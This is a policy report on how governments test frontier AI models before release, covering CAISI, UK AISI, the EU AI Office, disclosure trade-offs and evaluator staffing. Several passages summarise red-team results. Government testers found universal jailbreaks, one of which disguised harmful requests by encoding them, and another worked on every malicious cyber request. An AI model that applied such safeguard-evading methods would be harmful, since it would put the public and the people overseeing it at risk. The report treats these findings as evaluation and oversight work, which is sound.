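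| Withdrawal | The same, plus good reason to think that limits on users or functions would fail | The developer or the Commission, while American export controls can have the same effect |

One well-documented flaw is enough to justify a fix, because a fix barely affects users. Withdrawing a model takes it away from everyone, so officials should first find out whether it would give attackers anything they couldn't get from another model. If the possible harm is irreversible, officials should decide based on a rough answer.

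Continued monitoring is easy to choose and then forget, so the developer and the official should agree on what to count, such as the number of accounts that try a particular technique, and on what level would trigger another test.

A government can also respond by protecting the likely targets. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. His department was also trying to fix them faster. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities helps no matter which model an attacker uses, including one that no government can restrict.

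De Mooy wants American reviews to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. The developer would receive written reasons, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority. Written reasons would have helped in June, when Anthropic received a letter that it says didn't describe the danger.

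### Tests that changed a product

Developers often change a model's safeguards around the time of a government test. The evidence that the test caused the change is strongest when the developer says it did.

CAISI found flaws when it attacked ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had restructured its safeguards, instead of patching a single technique, because government testers had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Both companies wanted to show the partnerships were working, but their statements are specific and they had no need to admit the flaws.

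UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The order of events suggests but doesn't establish that the jailbreak prompted at least some of the updates.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version, so the institute couldn't confirm that the updates worked. This was a serious gap because customers were already using GPT-5.5 when the results came out. A re-test should use the exact configuration that customers will get, and developers should allow time for it before release.

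It is harder to show that a government test changed a release plan. The US government lifted its limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 after reviewing the models, but it hasn't published the results that persuaded it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes capability tests by CAISI and UK AISI without linking either to a decision, but it cites one of the company's own tests as evidence against rating the model "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety policy. The government results may still have given OpenAI more confidence in its rating.

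### The pause in CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The administration has not published any such instruction.

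Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role in testing and was not objecting to the executive order.

Despite the pause, CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, as well as a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3. But on 8 November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. No public announcement had lifted the pause by early December.

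The center, now called CAISSI, still issued its practices for AI incidents in October and draft guidance in November, so "stopped publishing its research" is too broad a description. The pause seems mainly to affect its reviews of American models, the ones most American customers would want to read.

In October, the company Scale AI published another piece of the center's work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale developed with the center. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that the answer could have a harmful use. The findings are useful, but Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, so its reports can't fully replace an independent government review.

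The public can also learn about government tests from a developer's system card. The GPT-5.5 card says that in CAISI's tests the model beat earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and was marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex when experts tried it, but it gives no scores for these tests. For UK AISI's testing, the card gives percentages, margins of error and the limits of the test. Either CAISI or OpenAI may have decided to omit the CAISI figures, and readers can't tell which.

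### How much to publish

Evaluators have good security reasons to keep parts of a test secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes most of the order's secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Publishing results can also be dangerous. Attackers can use a detailed report on an unfixed jailbreak as instructions, and can learn what to try from a report that a model can break into a particular product.

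Keeping the questions secret also keeps the test useful. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the questions without gaining the broader skill. If a government published all its questions, it would soon need new ones.

Keeping the results secret can weaken both accountability and security. Hickok writes that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A developer's own staff might not learn why their model crossed the threshold if they lack security clearance. Many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure wouldn't learn the results either, although they are among the people who most need a warning.

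Outsiders also can't check whether politics influenced a secret finding, and critics already fear political influence at CAISI. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety testing, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public.

The two cases mostly concern different information, so a government can satisfy much of both. De Mooy argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. American export rules for encryption long worked this way, with public limits on key length and classified assessment methods. She proposes publishing annual figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and promptly announcing any restriction.

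Attackers can learn something about a model from the outcome of its evaluation alone. If the government lets only selected defenders use the model, attackers will conclude that it is good at hacking. But developers usually advertise that ability themselves, so keeping the outcome secret would protect very little.

Governments have three broad options:

- **Full publication** includes the questions, transcripts and scores. It is best for tests that contain nothing dangerous and that the evaluator plans to retire, because other researchers can repeat them.
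- **A public summary with a classified annex** suits most tests of dangerous abilities. The public sees the conclusion and how strong the evidence is, while cleared officials and the developer's cleared staff see the details. Congress or Parliament should be able to have someone compare the two versions, or the summary could leave out the most important finding.
- **Complete secrecy** makes sense for a short time, for example while a developer fixes a jailbreak that still works. It should end on a set date unless a senior official gives written reasons to extend it.

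UK AISI is closest to the second option. It still publishes results on named American models, including its September test of GPT-6 Astra. This makes the American pause harder to justify on security grounds alone, because a close ally has published similar findings about the same companies' models.

### What a usable public summary contains

Most of these examples come from the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which is worth imitating because it is short and fairly candid.

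| Item | Why readers need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | A later version may be stronger | GPT-5.5 testers received a "representative launch checkpoint" and another with fewer refusals |
| Access | Limited access can hide an ability | The way Kimi K3 was hosted restricted the testers to a selection of cyber tests |
| Methods | A different budget or set of tools can change the score | Each attempt on the simulated network had a limit of 100 million tokens |
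| Result | A score means little without a comparison | Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5 |
| Uncertainty | Small tests produce rough estimates | Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wider margin than other models' because it came from one benchmark |
| What the testers withheld | Readers can judge whether it matters | The report left the best American models unnamed and gave no reason |

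NIST also states that the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Without that sentence, a reader might think any customer could get the same performance from them. The page notes an update on 12 August but doesn't describe what changed. A summary that officials rely on should list its corrections.

GPT-5.5's results show why the scoring method matters. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% on UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks if one success in five attempts counted as a pass, but 66.7% on a single attempt. Either figure would be accurate in a press release, but the higher one is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one to an attacker who may get only one chance.

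The card gives the first score as 90.5% ± 12.9%, a range that extends above 100%. Both numbers match 19 tasks solved out of 21. If that was the count, the Wilson formula used earlier gives a more sensible range of about 71% to 97%. GPT-5.4's score of 71.4% matches 15 tasks out of 21, so the two models apparently differed by only four tasks, which readers could have seen easily if the card had included the counts.

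### Joint tests by the international network

Governments can share methods, results or the models themselves. Methods are the easiest to share, and they have been the main subject of the international network of AI institutes. The United States convened the network in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine other founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

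The network ran three joint tests in its first year:

1. **November 2024.** American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented answers that a supplied text didn't support.
2. **February 2025.** Singapore led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. AI systems that graded the answers also weren't always as reliable as human reviewers.
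3. **July 2025.** Members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cyberattacks. They concentrated on how to test agents well and did not try to rank the models.

The clearest lesson for officials, from the second test, is that a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. A country therefore can't assume that an American or British result applies to its own users. The exercises provide much less evidence about sharing unreleased frontier models, because sharing them requires the developer's consent and sometimes its government's.

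### The American request to test first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report of 24 September relayed in Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

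On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. A senior American official told Politico that the White House's policy for every new frontier model was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the model.

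The request may explain Anthropic's decision, but neither the company nor the White House has said so publicly. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access. He also said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This fits the American policy only if US agencies had already reviewed Astra. They may have done so, since OpenAI had submitted it to them.

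A short head start for American agencies is defensible if they use it to fix flaws in their own systems. But Britain uses much of the same software and would benefit from fixing those flaws at the same time. Testing in sequence also leaves the second institute less time. If a developer offers a model 30 days before release and American agencies take 20, UK AISI has ten days to find anything they missed, and the developer has even less time to fix it. Parallel tests by teams with different tools would make better use of the 30 days.

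On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The British government confirmed the outcome the next day, when Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the US government to retain access to the most powerful models before release. The terms remain unknown.

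Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI still receives OpenAI models with their safeguards off, as its December results on GPT-6.2 Astra confirm. Those results don't show whether Anthropic has resumed giving the institute its most capable models before release.

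## Building the staff, money and facilities

Access to a model is of little use to a government without staff who can test it. In 2026 Britain spent about eight times as much on its institute as the United States did on CAISI. The European Union had the strongest legal powers of the three, but its evaluation unit was small.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | — | 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models |
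| Annual budget | £66 million, before new money announced in October 2026 | $10 million | — |
| Computing power | Priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion | — | — |
| Secure facilities | — | Can run tests in classified settings | — |
| Pay | Below the private sector | — | — |
| Legal standing | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Part of the Commerce Department, with no statute of its own | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act |

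A dash means the figure is missing rather than zero, and the body may have published it elsewhere. The British figures for staff, budget and computing come from AISI's website as of June 2026. The American budget figure comes from the Associated Press, and the European staff count comes from The Next Web in July.

The two staff figures measure different things. UK AISI's 100 include people who research how to make models safer, while the European 36 may include some who don't run tests. The £1.5 billion is the value of national computing programmes that other British researchers also use, so it can't be added to the institute's budget.

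### How secure the money is

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the British government set aside £240 million for UK AISI in June 2025. The review fixed day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the money comes to between £60 million and £80 million a year, which is consistent with the institute's own figure. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the government announced another £120 million on 24 October 2026. Spread over three years, the increase alone would be £40 million a year, about five times CAISI's budget.

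OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money, the Associated Press reports. The request may be self-interested, because an understaffed office can delay a release as easily as a strict one.

CAISI's funding is less secure because no statute establishes the center. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the center into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriations law.

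UK AISI has no statute either, so ministers can move it or change its work when they reorganise the government. Its website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by September a parliamentary committee was addressing a letter to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The institute has kept its funding through such changes only because successive ministers wanted it to.

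### What each resource makes possible

**Domain specialists** can tell whether a model's answer would work. Without a chemist, testers can count how often a model refuses a question about nerve agents, but they can't tell a useful answer from a plausible but wrong one. One good specialist can write questions and mark answers for many models, so a government may need only a few in each subject.

Engineers who are good at elicitation keep a test from understating what a model can do, but they need plenty of computing power. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate the cyber risk of new models and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

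Computing for evaluations could cost more than a small office can afford. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits. Twenty evaluations a year at that price would cost $8 million, leaving CAISI $2 million for salaries and everything else. An office that can't afford this has to rely on free computing from developers.

**Cleared staff and secure rooms** let a government use classified information in its test questions. They are slow to arrange because background checks can take months, and a cleared biologist who leaves is hard to replace quickly. Borrowing cleared staff helps, and CAISI can already call on weapons experts from other departments.

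Test ranges, the simulated systems that agents attack, go out of date quickly. Models had already beaten UK AISI's Zero Energy range by the time the institute published its first results. The institute therefore has to keep building harder ranges, which makes them a recurring expense.

People who can assess a safety case may be the cheapest resource and the easiest to neglect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A skilled assessor notices when a developer's tests don't support its conclusion. The European Union's Model Reports will be much more useful if the AI Office has enough skilled assessors.

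Smaller institutes can save some engineering work by using the many evaluation tools that UK AISI gives away, including a testing framework called Inspect. AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted UK AISI's tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

### Hiring people who have worked for developers

Developers did almost all the testing of frontier models until 2023, so most of the experienced staff a government can hire are former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

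UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has drawn such people into government although it pays less than private companies. Its job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers candidates "direct lines" to the prime minister's office and work with developers and governments around the world, which a company can't easily match.

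The American government treated a similar background as a reason to remove Collin Burns after four days as CAISI's director in April 2026. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, Tom's Hardware reports.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall. Both accounts could be true, but only the Post's explains why the department would choose someone and drop him within days.

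Burns's appointment posed a real conflict of interest. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and a director who had recently worked at the company might favour old colleagues, or be harsh on them to show he was impartial. But Burns had already given up his Anthropic equity, the clearest financial tie, and the government could have had a deputy handle Anthropic's tests. If officials were instead worried about his loyalty during the administration's dispute with the company, no ethics rule would have resolved that concern.

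The case probably made the next search harder, because candidates now know that they could sell their shares, move house and still lose the job within a week. Axios reported on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, the center's parent body, took over as acting director while keeping his existing job. The center has also lost other staff, according to the Associated Press. UK AISI changed leaders in 2026 too. In June its website named Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. By November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). UK AISI still has more than 100 technical staff, so a change of leaders does it less damage.

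To use developers' former employees safely, governments can require them to sell shares, disclose old contracts and stay out of decisions about a former employer. The last requirement is hard for a small office to apply. If two people in a team of six used to work for the developer under test, it removes a third of the team, possibly including whoever knows the model best. A reasonable compromise is to let them help design the test while others run it and write the conclusion.

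A government that recruited only people who had never worked for a developer would exclude many of the best testers without removing every conflict of interest. Universities, security companies, intelligence agencies and national laboratories all have capable candidates, but most would need months of practice with frontier models. An academic may also have research money from a developer or hope to join one later.

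People also leave government for developers. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, questioned the plan of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She asked in her letter whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. At a testing institute, stepping aside is probably not enough for anyone who currently works for a developer, because the influence of a current salary doesn't fade as that of a past job does.

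Support from AI companies can give a whole government a conflict of interest. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it won't test its donors' models. But the same government tests those models, and a minister might hesitate to publish a damaging result about a company that supports a flagship project.

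New public bodies will also compete for the same small group of people. The British Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes two bills in the United States. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The BRIDGE AI Act would let the cybersecurity agency CISA bring in specialists from national laboratories, research centres, universities and companies under a pilot programme. Temporary placements can fill a gap quickly, but people who expect to return to a developer need stricter limits than permanent staff.

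### Europe's part-time experts

The European Commission has tried to widen its expertise without hiring every expert it needs. Members of its scientific panel have experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and the effects of AI on society, according to The Brussels Times. A separate Advisory Forum includes companies and deals with broader matters such as technical standards, so it is a poor source of independent testers.

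The panel's 60 experts have other jobs. If each gave the AI Office ten working days a year, the total would be 600 days, or 120 weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that would add the equivalent of fewer than three full-time people to the unit of 36. The panel is mainly valuable because it can supply a rare specialist for a particular question or tell the staff that a test is badly designed.

The Commission has also created the post of lead scientific adviser to help keep the AI Office's evaluations scientifically sound. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contracts like these can provide test questions and software that the office keeps after the contractor leaves. The office still needs permanent staff to write the specifications and notice if a contractor delivers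 a weak test.

### How many evaluators a government needs

An official can estimate the minimum size of a testing team with a short sum. Suppose developers release 20 models a year that need a test, and each test takes six evaluators four weeks:

20 × 6 × 4 = 480 person-weeks

After holidays, illness and training, a full-time employee might work 44 weeks a year, so the tests would need about 11 people (480 / 44).

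Eleven evaluators would be enough only if releases were spread out, because they could fully staff one test and most of a second. If four developers released models in the same month, the office would need 24 evaluators at once, which means about 28 on the payroll to cover normal leave.

How often would that happen? With 20 four-week tests spread over 52 weeks, an average of about 1.5 would be running at any time. If releases came at random, the number running would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events:

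| Evaluators available | Tests they can run at once | Share of the time when more tests are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 20% |
| 18 | 3 | 7% |
| 24 | 4 | 2% |

Developers often answer a rival's release with their own, so real overlaps are probably more common than this. Keeping 24 permanent evaluators for a rare peak would still be wasteful if they had nothing else to do between tests. Fortunately, there is plenty:

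| Work | Illustrative assumption | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of new releases | 20 tests, six people, four weeks | 480 |
| Re-tests after a fix | 10 tests, three people, two weeks | 60 |
| Further evaluations after a report | 10 tests, three people, two weeks | 60 |
| Building tools and test ranges | Six people all year | 264 |
| Total | | 864 |

The total comes to about 20 full-time staff. In a month with four releases, the office could pause its other work and put all 20 on the tests, but it would still be four people short. It could borrow four from outside or give the least worrying model a shorter test. If the office paused its other work too often, it would never finish the harder tests it needs for the next generation of models.

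These figures leave out managers, lawyers, security staff and the people who keep the computers running. They may also understate how long each test takes, because someone has to review the agents' steps as well as their final answers, and one agent may take thousands of steps. AI systems can do some of this review, but staff then have to check their work.

The calculation suggests that a government that wants to test most major releases should have a team of about 20 as a sensible minimum. UK AISI's technical staff is at least five times that size, but the institute also funds outside research, develops safeguards and advises other governments. A team of five could serve a smaller country well by checking other institutes' results and testing what those institutes leave out, such as safeguards in the country's own language.

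Officials could make such estimates easier to check by publishing how many people run tests. In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what the British government was doing to strengthen UK AISI's capacity and resources. The minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the institute's partnerships but gave no figures for its capacity or resources.

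### What outsiders can do, and what government should keep

Outside evaluators can supply most of the labour. They can attack safeguards, build simulated networks, provide a specialist for a month, or repeat a test to check the result. The government itself should set the question, judge the evidence and decide what to do. A contractor that sets its own question can avoid the one it finds hardest, and the people who answer to voters should decide how much risk is acceptable.

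Judging the evidence is the task governments are most likely to outsource by accident. A department may start by hiring a contractor for a difficult test, then stop employing anyone who could have run the test itself. After a few years it can no longer tell a good result from a bad one. A department can guard against this fairly cheaply by keeping enough staff to rerun the most important part of each test.

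Aviation shows why regulators delegate and how delegation can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Aviation regulators have long delegated work, and flying became extremely safe during that time.

It failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software more powerful, but key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react quickly. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

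In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and gave those employees more protection from pressure by their managers. For critical systems, the agency must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react before it delegates certain findings.

Three of these lessons carry over well to AI:

- **Keep the new risks in-house.** An outside evaluator can safely repeat a well-understood hacking test. Government staff should look first at an ability that no earlier model had, because nobody yet knows which assumptions will prove wrong.
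- **Check again after changes.** Boeing's software became more dangerous after early assessments of it. A developer can similarly retrain a model or give it better tools after an evaluator has finished, so the developer should have to report such changes.
- **Protect the people doing the checking.** An employee who can lose a job for raising a problem is a weak safeguard, even if the regulator has formally appointed that employee.

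The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and it works from detailed standards that engineers have developed over decades. CAISI and UK AISI have neither advantage, and they may have weeks to evaluate a model, whereas the FAA has years to review an aircraft. They therefore have less chance to catch a contractor's mistake before release, which is a reason to delegate more cautiously than the FAA did.

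The AI Office resembles the FAA more in its legal powers than in the size of its staff. It has so few people that it may have to rely heavily on outside experts' conclusions. Hiring another 20 strong evaluators would probably improve European oversight more than adding another legal power would.
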